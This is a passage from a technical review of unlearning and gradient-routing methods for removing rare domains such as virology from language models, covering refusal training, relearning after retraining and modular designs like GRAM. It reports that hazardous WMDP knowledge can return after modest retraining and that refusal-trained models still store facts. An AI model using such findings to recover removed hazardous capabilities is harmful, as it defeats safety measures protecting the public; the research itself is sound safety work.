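For a similar loss of general ability, the model forgot the rare facts faster and more fully than the common ones. It often still answered reworded questions about the common facts. Even when it stopped answering them, it still classified the right answer as true when shown the question and answer together, and its score on that test stayed above 99%.

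The counts are rough. For example, the rare group of books includes *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, with a count of 128, because few texts print the full title. The common and rare Wikipedia questions also cover different kinds of facts. Several of the most common ones are about which continent a country is on, which leaves few possible answers, while the rare ones include one about who published a video game. The capitals and books are better comparisons because each set contains only one kind of fact.

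As in the biographies, few of these facts are very rare. The rare group includes Oranjestad, the capital of Aruba, even though the two names appear together 44,341 times. The evidence supports a frequency effect among facts with roughly a hundred to several million appearances, and applying it to rarer facts requires extrapolation.

### Failing to answer and no longer storing

A model can stop answering questions about a fact but still store it. Refusal training is the clearest case in the GPT-2 experiments. The models learned to reply "I don't know", but they could still complete at least 98% of the targeted biographies in every group. The frequency effect disappeared because the training had hardly changed the stored facts.

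Gradient ascent did impair biography completion, but it damaged question answering more. For people in neither the forget set nor the retain set, the question score fell by 25% and biography completion by only 10%. The model therefore lost some of its skill at answering questions of that type. This fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding that a model can depend on different neurons for the same fact in different tasks. The gap was wider in larger models, which suppressed answers to the targeted questions more successfully and kept more of the biographies.

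*ShadowBench* (2026) reports tests of unlearned models with indirect questions about popular and obscure people and things. For popular subjects, the models reconstructed the forbidden name in their written reasoning more than 74% of the time. They never did so for obscure subjects, but they still answered 60–90% of the questions that linked one of a subject's attributes to another. A test that looked only for the name would have suggested that the models had forgotten the obscure subjects.

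Researchers disagree on what unlearning should achieve. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), some require only that a model avoid producing the unwanted content, while others want it to reply that it doesn't know. A model trained to refuse would pass the second test even if it still stored the biographies it was supposed to forget.

### Random strings and natural stories

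Ghosal and colleagues' experiment with children's stories does not show whether rare text is easier to remove. Random strings were easier to remove than natural stories, but both kinds of text appeared equally often, so the strings were atypical rather than rare.

The researchers tried two ways of choosing which neurons to ablate in the model, which had about 344 million parameters. One was to train a mask, as Elhelo and colleagues did for single facts. The other, *integrated gradients*, estimates each neuron's contribution by adding up gradients as the neuron's value rises from zero to its normal level. Integrated gradients was the method that mostly failed on the stories, though it generally damaged the rest of the model less than the mask did.

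The losses on the repeated stories and on new stories also fell at the same time. By contrast, when a network memorizes wrong labels, it tends to do so in a separate phase, after learning the general pattern. Ghosal and colleagues take the simultaneous drop as a sign that the network used the same machinery to memorize the repeated stories and to predict stories in general.

### Why training may reuse general features

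They also prove a theorem about a much simpler network with two linear layers. Some input directions carry general features, and another carries something unique to one repeated example. The network already fits the other examples and has to change its output on the repeated one by Δ.

One solution attaches the whole change to the unique direction, which adds ‖Δ‖² to the sum of the squared weights. A developer could later delete the change without affecting anything else.

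The other solution spreads the change over *k* general directions already in use and one new direction. Each part is at most ‖Δ‖/(*k* + 1), so the sum of the squared weights rises by at most

‖Δ‖²/(*k* + 1) + 2‖Δ‖(*σ*₁ + … + *σ*ₖ)/(*k* + 1)

where the *σ*ᵢ are the strengths with which the network already uses the general directions. With ‖Δ‖ = 2, three general directions and strengths of 0.1, the separate solution adds 4 and the spread-out one at most 1.3.

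Gradient descent with suitable starting weights and very small steps ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. It therefore doesn't end at the fully separate solution, even though that solution fits the data equally well.

The theorem assumes that a spread-out solution exists that fits every example, so it doesn't show that training always entangles memories. The assumption may fail if the other examples leave no freedom in how the network uses the general directions. The theorem also doesn't determine how entangled the final solution is, and it doesn't model random strings. Still, it suggests why random strings might differ from stories. A random string offers few general features to reuse, so the network has to rely more on whatever is unique to that string.

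Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, found a similar difference with unlearning instead of ablation. Examples unlike the rest of the training data took more steps to unlearn, but the model lost less general performance for a given quality of unlearning. Unlearning typical examples reduced performance quickly. Whether atypical text is easier to remove therefore depends on whether we measure the number of steps or the loss of general performance.

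### Why strongly memorized images score as harder

An earlier study of image classifiers seems to contradict both findings. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) used Feldman's memorization score, which measures how much including an example in training improves accuracy on that example. They formed three forget sets of 3,000 images each, with the lowest, middle and highest scores. Images with high scores are usually atypical or mislabelled. For most unlearning methods, the high-scoring images were the hardest to unlearn.

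The explanation lies largely in how they measured success. Their standard was a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. If *d* is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model, the score is

(1 − *d* on the forget set) · (1 − *d* on the retain set) · (1 − *d* on new images)

In an invented example, the original model labels every image in two forget sets correctly. The first set contains typical cats, and a retrained model would still get 98% of them right because it has seen other cats. Doing nothing leaves a difference of 0.02, so the first factor is 0.98. The second set contains odd images, and a retrained model would get only 10% of them right. An unlearning method that cuts accuracy from 100% to 40% still leaves a difference of 0.30, so the factor is 0.70. The second set therefore counts as harder to unlearn, even though its accuracy fell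 by 60 percentage points while accuracy on the first set didn't change.

Several methods showed this pattern, leaving accuracy very high on the low-scoring images and lowering it substantially on the high-scoring ones. Methods that train the model on wrong labels reversed the ranking. They lowered accuracy on typical images below that of the retrained model, which counts as an error. On one dataset, the best combination that Zhao and colleagues tried left the low-scoring images alone and used different methods for the other two groups.

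The memorization score also doesn't measure how strongly a model remembers a fact. If 1,000 texts state that Paris is the capital of France, leaving out one changes almost nothing, so that text scores near zero. Its influence takes no work to remove, but removing the fact means overcoming the effect of all 1,000 texts. Krishnan and colleagues tried to remove facts, as would someone who wants to remove virology.

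Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the forget set and the retain set overlap in the network's last internal layer. More overlap made unlearning harder for every method. Yet the forget sets with high, middle and low memorization scores all overlapped heavily with the retain set. An image can therefore be atypical without occupying a separate region of that layer, so unusual content may not always have its own capacity.

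### What the experiments varied

The conflict mostly disappears once we compare what the researchers varied and how they measured success.

| Study | What differed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | Exposure count | Recall after unlearning | Model lost rare facts more fully |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Typicality, at equal exposure | Removal and damage to other text | Random strings were easier |
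| Baluta and colleagues | Typicality | Steps, and damage to performance | Atypical text took longer but cost less |
| Zhao and colleagues | Dependence on each example | Match with a retrained model | Images with low scores were easier |

Facts that a model sees more often in training seem harder to remove, probably in part because the memory is stronger. Removing material does more damage when it resembles other text. These two effects can oppose each other for the same material, and none of the four studies varied both exposure count and typicality to compare them.

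How easy removal looks can also depend on how it is measured. Ablations in Pythia stopped exact recitation of natural passages with little damage, but a single wrong token is enough to end an exact recitation. Ghosal and colleagues measured the loss on the whole text, which may partly explain why their stories looked harder to remove.

### Invented facts added by finetuning

Many unlearning tests use facts that researchers added by *finetuning*, a short round of further training on a small dataset. TOFU, for example, supplies about 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, so the model can only have learned each fact from the added text. These facts are rare, but they are a poor substitute for rare facts from pretraining.

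In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning in a 13-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text. They finetuned it on 100 invented people, then made it unlearn 50 of them. Separately, they made it unlearn 20 real celebrities whom it already knew well. Unlearning the invented people lowered a general test score by at most about 10% of its original value, while unlearning the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%.

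The difference is large, but only part of it may come from when the model learned the facts. Celebrities are common in pretraining data, so the comparison also varies how often the model saw the people. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, for the invented people, but they don't mention using it for the celebrities. The choice of which weights to train can matter a great deal. In another of their comparisons, gradient ascent lowered the general score from 75.1 to either 71.1 or 48.8, depending on whether it could also change the part that connects images to the language model.

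Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, matching real faces with invented ones and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and using the same training settings for each. In two models, finetuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the forget set, while pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a difference in the same direction for text-only models.

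Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. A developer can remove finetuned facts at no cost to older knowledge by restoring the weights from before finetuning. Pretrained facts have no such earlier version. If unlearning has to lower the score on a pretrained fact by *γ*, they prove that the score on other knowledge falls by at least

*μγ*²/(2*K*²) − *ε*₀*γ*/*K*

We can derive a bound of this form in two steps. If the target score changes by at most *K* per unit of distance in weight space, the weights must move at least *γ*/*K*. If the score on other knowledge curves downward at a rate of at least *μ* and its initial slope is at most *ε*₀, a move of that length lowers that score by at least the amount shown. That amount is positive only when the curvature is large enough relative to the slope.

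That condition is doubtful for rare facts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues' work suggests that some rare facts depend on directions in which the average loss is nearly flat. Moving along such a direction would do very little damage to other knowledge, so the bound wouldn't apply. The theorem is therefore a better argument about well-known facts, such as the capital of France, than about rare ones.

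Finetuned facts also differ from rare pretrained facts in timing. The model sees all the copies of a finetuned fact shortly before unlearning begins, while the copies of a rare pretrained fact are scattered over trillions of tokens. If the model can still recall the pretrained fact, that memory has already survived many updates from other text. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) put models through several finetuning stages, including one on TOFU, and found that the outcome of an identical unlearning stage also depended on the order of the earlier stages.

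Testing on facts added by finetuning can therefore make rare knowledge look easier to remove than it is. Krishnan and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing their invented biographies into training from the start, and by using real facts that OLMo learned in pretraining.

### What returns after a little retraining

Knowledge that a model seems to have lost often returns quickly. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. Rewording prompts, trying to bypass refusals, giving examples and rounding the weights to 4 bits recovered almost nothing, but retraining brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

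*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned models with models retrained without the data to be forgotten (the forget set), to distinguish recovering knowledge from learning it anew. When trained on five examples from the forget set, models unlearned with two of the tested methods reached 90% accuracy sooner than the retrained models.

The same problem affects hazardous knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. A modest amount of retraining raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for one unlearning method and 30 for another. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities.

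It isn't clear whether rare facts return more slowly than common ones after unlearning. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) comes closest to testing this. The researchers finetuned Llama 2 7B on text containing the name pair "Anthony Mark", varying how often the pair appeared. They then unlearned the pair until the model never produced it, and retrained the model on related text. They concluded that recovery depends on how strongly the retraining text correlates with the forgotten knowledge. If so, we would expect frequent pairs to return more easily, but the researchers had added the pair by finetuning, so the result may not apply to facts learned in pretraining.

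A fact's own frequency may also matter less during recovery. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that a measure of how accessible forgotten knowledge remained predicted how much a model recovered overall (a correlation of 0.35) and how many steps this took (−0.70), but not which facts returned. The proposed explanation is that retraining on a few facts reopens a route that many facts share. If so, a rare fact could return along with common ones, as long as unlearning had only blocked the route.

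The biographies used by Krishnan and colleagues would allow a direct test. Researchers could make a model unlearn the frequent and rare groups until it completed both groups' biographies equally badly, retrain it on a few people from each group, and compare recovery on the rest. A model never trained on either group would serve as the baseline.

### A rare domain in ordinary scientific language

None of these experiments removed a whole domain that is rare in pretraining but written like the rest of science, so applying their results to virology is an inference. Virology's rarity should make its specific facts easier to suppress, but its similarity to other scientific text should make removing it more damaging to related knowledge.

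The effects would probably appear in different parts of the domain. A virus's host may appear in thousands of texts, while a laboratory detail appears in 50. If the model has learned both, we expect unlearning to remove the detail first. Removing the host as well would require stronger or longer unlearning, which would probably raise the loss on related subjects such as cell biology. A detail that appears in only three papers may need no unlearning, because the model may never have stored it.

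Adding cell biology to the retain set should limit the damage. But it would also preserve the features that virology shares with cell biology, such as those for proteins and cell membranes. Someone who later retrained the model on a few virology papers would then have to restore only the facts specific to viruses.

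## Giving a rare domain its own parameters during training

Unlearning is applied after ordinary training has determined where a network stores its knowledge. A developer who knows before training which knowledge might need to be removed can instead choose where to store it, by labelling the training text and letting each kind of text update only certain weights.

The usual baseline is *data filtering*, which means training a model without the unwanted text. A filtered model never stored that text, so retraining has nothing to restore. But filtering works only if the developer finds nearly all of the text, and each run produces one model with fixed knowledge. A developer would need five pretraining runs to offer one model that knows none of four sensitive domains and four models that each know a different one.

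### Routing updates by label

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to get a similar result from a single run. An ordinary update changes each weight *w* by its gradient *g* times the learning rate *η*. In its simplest form, *gradient routing* adds a factor *m* that depends on both the weight and the label of the text:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m* · *g*

The text updates the weight as usual if *m* is 1 and leaves it unchanged if *m* is 0. The factor affects only the updates, so all the neurons still contribute to every prediction. Cloud and colleagues apply the factor to the gradient as it flows back through a layer's outputs, so their version also changes the updates in earlier layers.

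They tested it on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens, including "RNA", "influenza" and "vaccine", and routed the updates from those tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. When they ablated these neurons after training, loss rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so the model needed the neurons for ordinary text as well as biology.

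The researchers then trained the model on web pages for 32 updates to repair the damage, and on two biology documents to see how much biology knowledge would return. Loss ended 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on web pages. The routing had separated some of the biology knowledge, but the rest of the network had also come to depend on the same neurons.

### Why strict separation fails

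Ghosal and colleagues studied this dependence in small models trained on children's stories. They divided the neurons in each MLP into memorization neurons and general neurons. Stories that appeared many times updated only the memorization neurons, and all other stories updated only the general neurons.

As a result, the model predicted new stories worse than a normally trained one, even with every neuron in place. The general neurons also no longer learned vocabulary, grammar and plot from the repeated stories. If the rare domain were virology, they would miss whatever they could have learned about statistics or scientific English from virology papers.

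Ablating the memorization neurons also raised the loss on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by *co-adaptation*, in which the general neurons learned to make predictions with the memorization neurons present, even though each group had its own training text. Suppose the right next word in a new story needs a score of 5, and the memorization neurons happen to contribute 2. The general neurons then learn to contribute only 3, so ablation leaves the score 2 points too low. The researchers prove for a simple linear network that ablation doesn't recover the network that training without the memorized example would have produced.

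### Sink neurons

To avoid both problems, Ghosal and colleagues let every text update the general neurons but activate each of the other neurons only for certain texts. In their small models, 70% of the neurons in each MLP are general. The remaining 30% form a pool of *sink neurons*. Each text has an identifier, and a fixed rule uses it to switch on about 30% of the pool, so a repeated story gets the same sink neurons every time it appears. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

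A sink neuron that is off outputs zero and gets no gradient, so the current text can't overwrite what the neuron has stored. There are far fewer sink neurons than stories, so each one is on for many stories, but it is off for about 70% of all stories. A shared neuron is on for every story, so training on one story can disturb what the neuron has stored about the others.

This difference lets memorization build up in the sink neurons. When a repeated story comes up again, its sink neurons already predict much of the wording, so the loss is low and the shared neurons get only a small update. Training on other stories gradually erases what the shared neurons memorized, but keeps reinforcing patterns common to many stories. The shared neurons also can't depend much on any one sink neuron, because each is often off.

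The researchers tested part of this account by showing a model the same story once every 40 updates. Under normal training, the loss on that story dropped after each exposure and climbed again before the next. With sink neurons, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower. In the main small-scale experiment, the loss on repeated stories began to rise late in training when the model had no sink neurons, which fits the idea that the shared neurons were losing their copies of those stories.

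Switching off the sinks only partly removed the memorized stories. Loss on the repeated stories was then about two thirds as high as in a model that had not memorized them, compared with almost zero in a normally trained model. Loss on new stories was about the same as after normal training.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from a general web collection, and a small part was repeated children's stories, which served as the rare domain. In normally trained models, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of this gap at both sizes. With the sinks off, the models still predicted new stories about as well as normally trained models, and at least as well as models that saw each story only once.

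The method depends on consistent identifiers. It still worked when 10% of them were wrong, but isolated the stories much less well at 50%. It also failed when each story switched on 70% of the pool, probably because the sinks then had too little protection.

This experiment removed the wording of particular stories and, by design, kept what the model had learned from them about the domain. If every virology paper had its own identifier, switching off the sinks would remove memorized sentences but leave most of the virology in the shared neurons. Removing the virology too would require one identifier for all virology papers. Ghosal and colleagues suggest shared identifiers of this kind but don't test them.

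### Removing biology learned from Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) targets a whole domain with *Selective Gradient Masking*. The method reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the domain and applies a different rule to each of three kinds of text.

| Text | During prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the domain | All weights active | Reserved only |
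| Labelled as other text | Reserved weights set to zero | General only |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | All |

The rule for other text limits co-adaptation because it trains the general weights to predict without the reserved ones. The method also masks the gradients of the weights instead of those flowing through a layer's outputs. Shilov and colleagues found that this damaged the rest of the model less than the original version of gradient routing and kept more of the domain out of the general weights.

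The model had 254 million parameters and was trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled 3.7% of the tokens as biology. In each layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons were reserved for biology. Two comparison models were trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

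After ablation, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. On the three neighbouring subjects, its loss was between those of the two filtered models. This is probably because articles outside the biology category also contain biology. The narrow filter leaves these articles in, and the broad filter removes their chemistry and medicine along with the biology.

The method slightly raised the loss on general subjects, by as much as training an ordinary model with 5% or 6% less compute would. By contrast, both filtered models did better on general subjects than the unfiltered one, because they used the saved compute to train on other articles.

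To test whether the biology knowledge had been removed, Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model. A model treated with a standard unlearning method after training needed 13 million biology tokens. The narrowly filtered model needed 85 million, and the broadly filtered and masked models each needed 92 million, about two thirds as much biology as the original corpus contained. The masked model resisted relearning partly because it was a slightly worse model overall. When they compared it with a less trained filtered model that had the same general loss, the two models learned biology at about the same rate in the later stages of retraining.

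### Absorption

Labels are never complete, and a model still learns from the documents a filter misses. Gradient routing can isolate the knowledge from some of these documents because of *absorption*, the tendency of knowledge from unlabelled examples to collect in parameters that have already specialized in their domain.

Cloud and colleagues proposed that labelled examples create useful features in the reserved part of the network, and that these features also respond to similar unlabelled text and reduce the prediction error on it. This would leave less error for the general weights to learn from. Suppose the general weights alone would give the right word a probability *p* of 10%, and the reserved weights raise it to 80%. The gradient on the word's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

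"Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks" describes an experiment that routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of a model with 303 million parameters. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Another experiment tried to remove a small model's ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing raised the model's loss on forest and tree stories more than filtering the labeled ones out of the training data did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

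Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes into the general weights. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They define *leakage* as

(Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

A filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In a model with 64 million parameters, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens had the same effect as 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, which is a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

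The figure probably overstates how complete the separation was. Loss falls fastest over the first tokens of a new language, so a model can learn far more from 965,000 tokens than 0.7% of what it learns from 144 million. Spanish is also an easy case, because it shares few words with English and, by these figures, supplied more than half of the training tokens. Virology is rare and resembles the text the model has to keep.

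Gradients from the same experiment partly support the proposed mechanism. Without masking, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than English text, but both languages produced updates of similar size in the general weights. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

### A shared core with small modules

Roland and colleagues applied these ideas to several rare domains at once in *gradient-routed auxiliary modules*, or GRAM, which they presented in July 2026. Each layer has a large core MLP that is always on and one small MLP, or module, for each rare domain. The layer's MLP output is

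*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + Σ *m*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*_in)

where *E*₁ is the core, the other *E*ᵢ are the modules, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. The label of the text sets the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned router.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module are both on. The paper always updates the module but updates the shared weights only half the time, so the shared weights still receive some of the training signal that strict separation discards. On ordinary text, the program switches on a random module 20% of the time so that the core learns to work both with and without the modules.

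The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of core text from educational web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus text from four rare domains. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each, or 0.25% of the total. The general papers were converted from PDF in the same way as the specialist ones. Without the general papers, a module might have seemed to hold knowledge of virology when it only held the formatting of scientific papers.

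### The compute ratio

A rise in loss of 0.1 can mean very different things in different domains and at different model sizes. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data, record its loss on each domain about 100 times, and fit the curve

*L*(*s*) = *A* · (*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*)

where *s* is the number of training steps. They then find the step at which the ordinary model had the same loss as the model they are testing, and divide it by the step that corresponds to the ordinary model's final loss. The result is the *compute ratio*.

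In an invented example with *α* = 0.1 and *s*₀ = 0, the ordinary model finishes with a loss of 2.50 and the tested model has a loss of 2.60. The compute ratio is (2.50/2.60)^10, or 0.68. The tested model is as good as the ordinary model was 68% of the way through training, although its loss is only 4% higher than the ordinary model's final loss.

A removed domain should score low, but even perfect removal doesn't bring the score to zero, because general knowledge of language helps predict any text. The table gives scores for models with about 26 million parameters trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the removable domains. The last column shows the scores on removed topics after brief retraining on them.

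| Method | Core text | Kept topics | Removed topics | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Separate MLP for each topic, no core | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's scores are within 0.02 of filtering's in every column. The unlearned model looked moderately successful at first but regained nearly everything after retraining.

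In the 800-million-parameter model, GRAM again performed about as well on core text, retained domains and removed domains as filtering did, with a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted retraining about as well. When the researchers gradually turned the virology module up from 0 to 1, the virology score rose to about 0.98 and the core-text score hardly changed. By the ablation test, the module therefore holds dedicated capacity, at least with respect to core text as a whole. The core text included general papers, but the researchers did not separately test cell biology, where we would expect the most damage.

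Training the core first and then adding a small adapter for each domain worked about as well as GRAM when only one adapter was on. With all four on, this approach did worse on every domain, whereas GRAM's modules could be combined freely.

### When half the labels are missing

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 400 million parameters after removing the labels from half of the data. The filtered model treated all unlabelled text as core text. GRAM switched on and updated the core and every module for unlabelled text.

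With all the modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the rare domains, against 0.85 for filtering. It did slightly worse on core text, scoring 0.96 against 0.99. The adapters also scored 0.85 on the rare domains, because their core had trained on the unlabelled half.

The result fits absorption, but the experiment doesn't test the mechanism directly. To make the design work, the researchers also had to cut each module from about 10% of the size of an ordinary model's MLP to 1.25%. They report scores only with every module off, so the experiment doesn't show whether modules that small had learned their domains well.

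### Larger models

Roland and colleagues studied the effect of scale by training models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the training data in proportion to model size and kept the rare domains at 1% of the core text. With both filtering and GRAM, scores on core text and virology stayed high at every size, while scores on the removed domains fell.

This fits the researchers' suspicion that small models improve on a rare domain mostly by learning general language, and that domain-specific learning contributes more as models grow. A filtered model can learn general language from other text but misses what is specific to the domain, so it falls further behind an ordinary model as both get larger.

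This is plausible and agrees with the knapsack argument, in which a growing model learns common material before rare details. But the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger model from that of more data. Each domain kept a share of about 0.25%, but its text grew from about 2.4 million tokens to about 250 million, so the larger models also saw about a hundred times as much virology.

Larger models also seemed more resistant to retraining, partly because the researchers retrained every model on the same amount of text, about half a million tokens per domain. That was more than a fifth of the domain's original text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so the trend is less certain at those sizes.

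All these results measure loss immediately after pretraining. Loss usually predicts performance on practical tasks, but the experiments don't show whether a model with its module turned off could still give someone useful help with a virology problem. They also don't cover instruction tuning or other later training, which could move knowledge between the modules and the core. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

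### What changes when the domain is rare

In the 800-million-parameter model, the researchers repeated Lisp text four times as often as its natural share would imply, and text from the other rare domains three times as often. They now think the repetition mainly made up for the way they had grouped the data, so it may not mean that a module needs extra exposure to learn a rare domain.

In most of these runs, each update used a batch of only one kind of text, so virology appeared in occasional batches of its own instead of making up a small part of many mixed ones. Roland and colleagues compared the two arrangements at 200 million parameters, without any repetition. The rare-domain scores are for domains that the model was supposed to keep.

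| Model | Batches | Core text | Rare domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One kind of text | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary | Mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRAM | One kind of text | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GRAM | Mixed | 0.99 | 1.11 |

With mixed batches, GRAM learned the rare domains better than the ordinary model, and its score on removed domains hardly changed (0.69 instead of 0.70). The researchers attribute the earlier weakness to core text diluting the small updates to each module. That can't be the whole explanation, since the ordinary model has no modules and still lost about two thirds as much as GRAM. The model may also have forgotten virology during the long gaps between virology batches, as in the experiments on single facts. The comparison used one run per setting, but it suggests that grouping affects rare text much more than common text.

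The experiment on the children's stories came closest to testing rarity itself. The researchers raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the tokens at 20%, so the average topic fell from 5% of the tokens to 1%. The models still learned the topics about equally well, with scores around 0.9. Scores on removed topics rose modestly, within a range of 0.65 to 0.74, so removal was slightly less complete. Roland and colleagues attribute this to having less text for isolating each topic. But the number of modules also rose, so rarity may not be the only cause.

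A module that is small relative to the network can still be large relative to its domain. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module had about 49 million parameters for 40 million tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store more than 2 bits per training token, in addition to whatever the core supplied. The Wikipedia experiment allocated capacity much more tightly, giving about 1.6% of the neurons and 3% of the attention heads to a domain that supplied 3.7% of the tokens. Neither experiment shows how small a module can be before it stops learning the domain.

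Rare domains especially need a shared core. DEMix, the design without one, gives each topic its own MLP of equal size and uses only one at a time, so an MLP trained on a single topic's stories has to learn grammar and common vocabulary from very little text. This explains the score of 0.18 on the kept topics better than it explains the 0.25 on core text, because the MLP for core text trained on 44 of the 48 topics. Roland and colleagues also blame the equal sizes, which suit neither a large core nor a small domain.

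### What happens without the masks

These methods show that a network can keep much of a rare domain in parameters reserved for that domain if the developer forces it to. They don't show that ordinary training would do the same, and one experiment by Roland and colleagues suggests it wouldn't. In the models trained on children's stories, they varied how often text from the removable topics could update the shared weights, while each topic's module was always available for that topic.

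| Chance of updating shared weights | Core text | Kept topics | Removed topics | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

At 100%, each topic still had a module that the other removable topics never updated, but switching the module off removed much less of the topic. Retraining then restored nearly all of the original performance. When training could use both the module and the shared weights, much of the topic ended up in the shared weights, and the model was better at everything as a result. The models were small and the stories were simple and very similar, so a larger model might store more of virology in its module.

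A separate test on a trained model supports the same conclusion. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes adding new experts to a mixture-of-experts model that had already learned hazardous biology, then using gradient masking to direct what it learned from further hazardous text into them. After the researchers deleted the new experts, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, where guessing gives about 25%. The masks had kept the new text from changing the original experts but had not removed the knowledge already there. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports success with parts added to frozen models of up to 32 billion parameters, but its targets were behaviours that the models learned during the later training itself.
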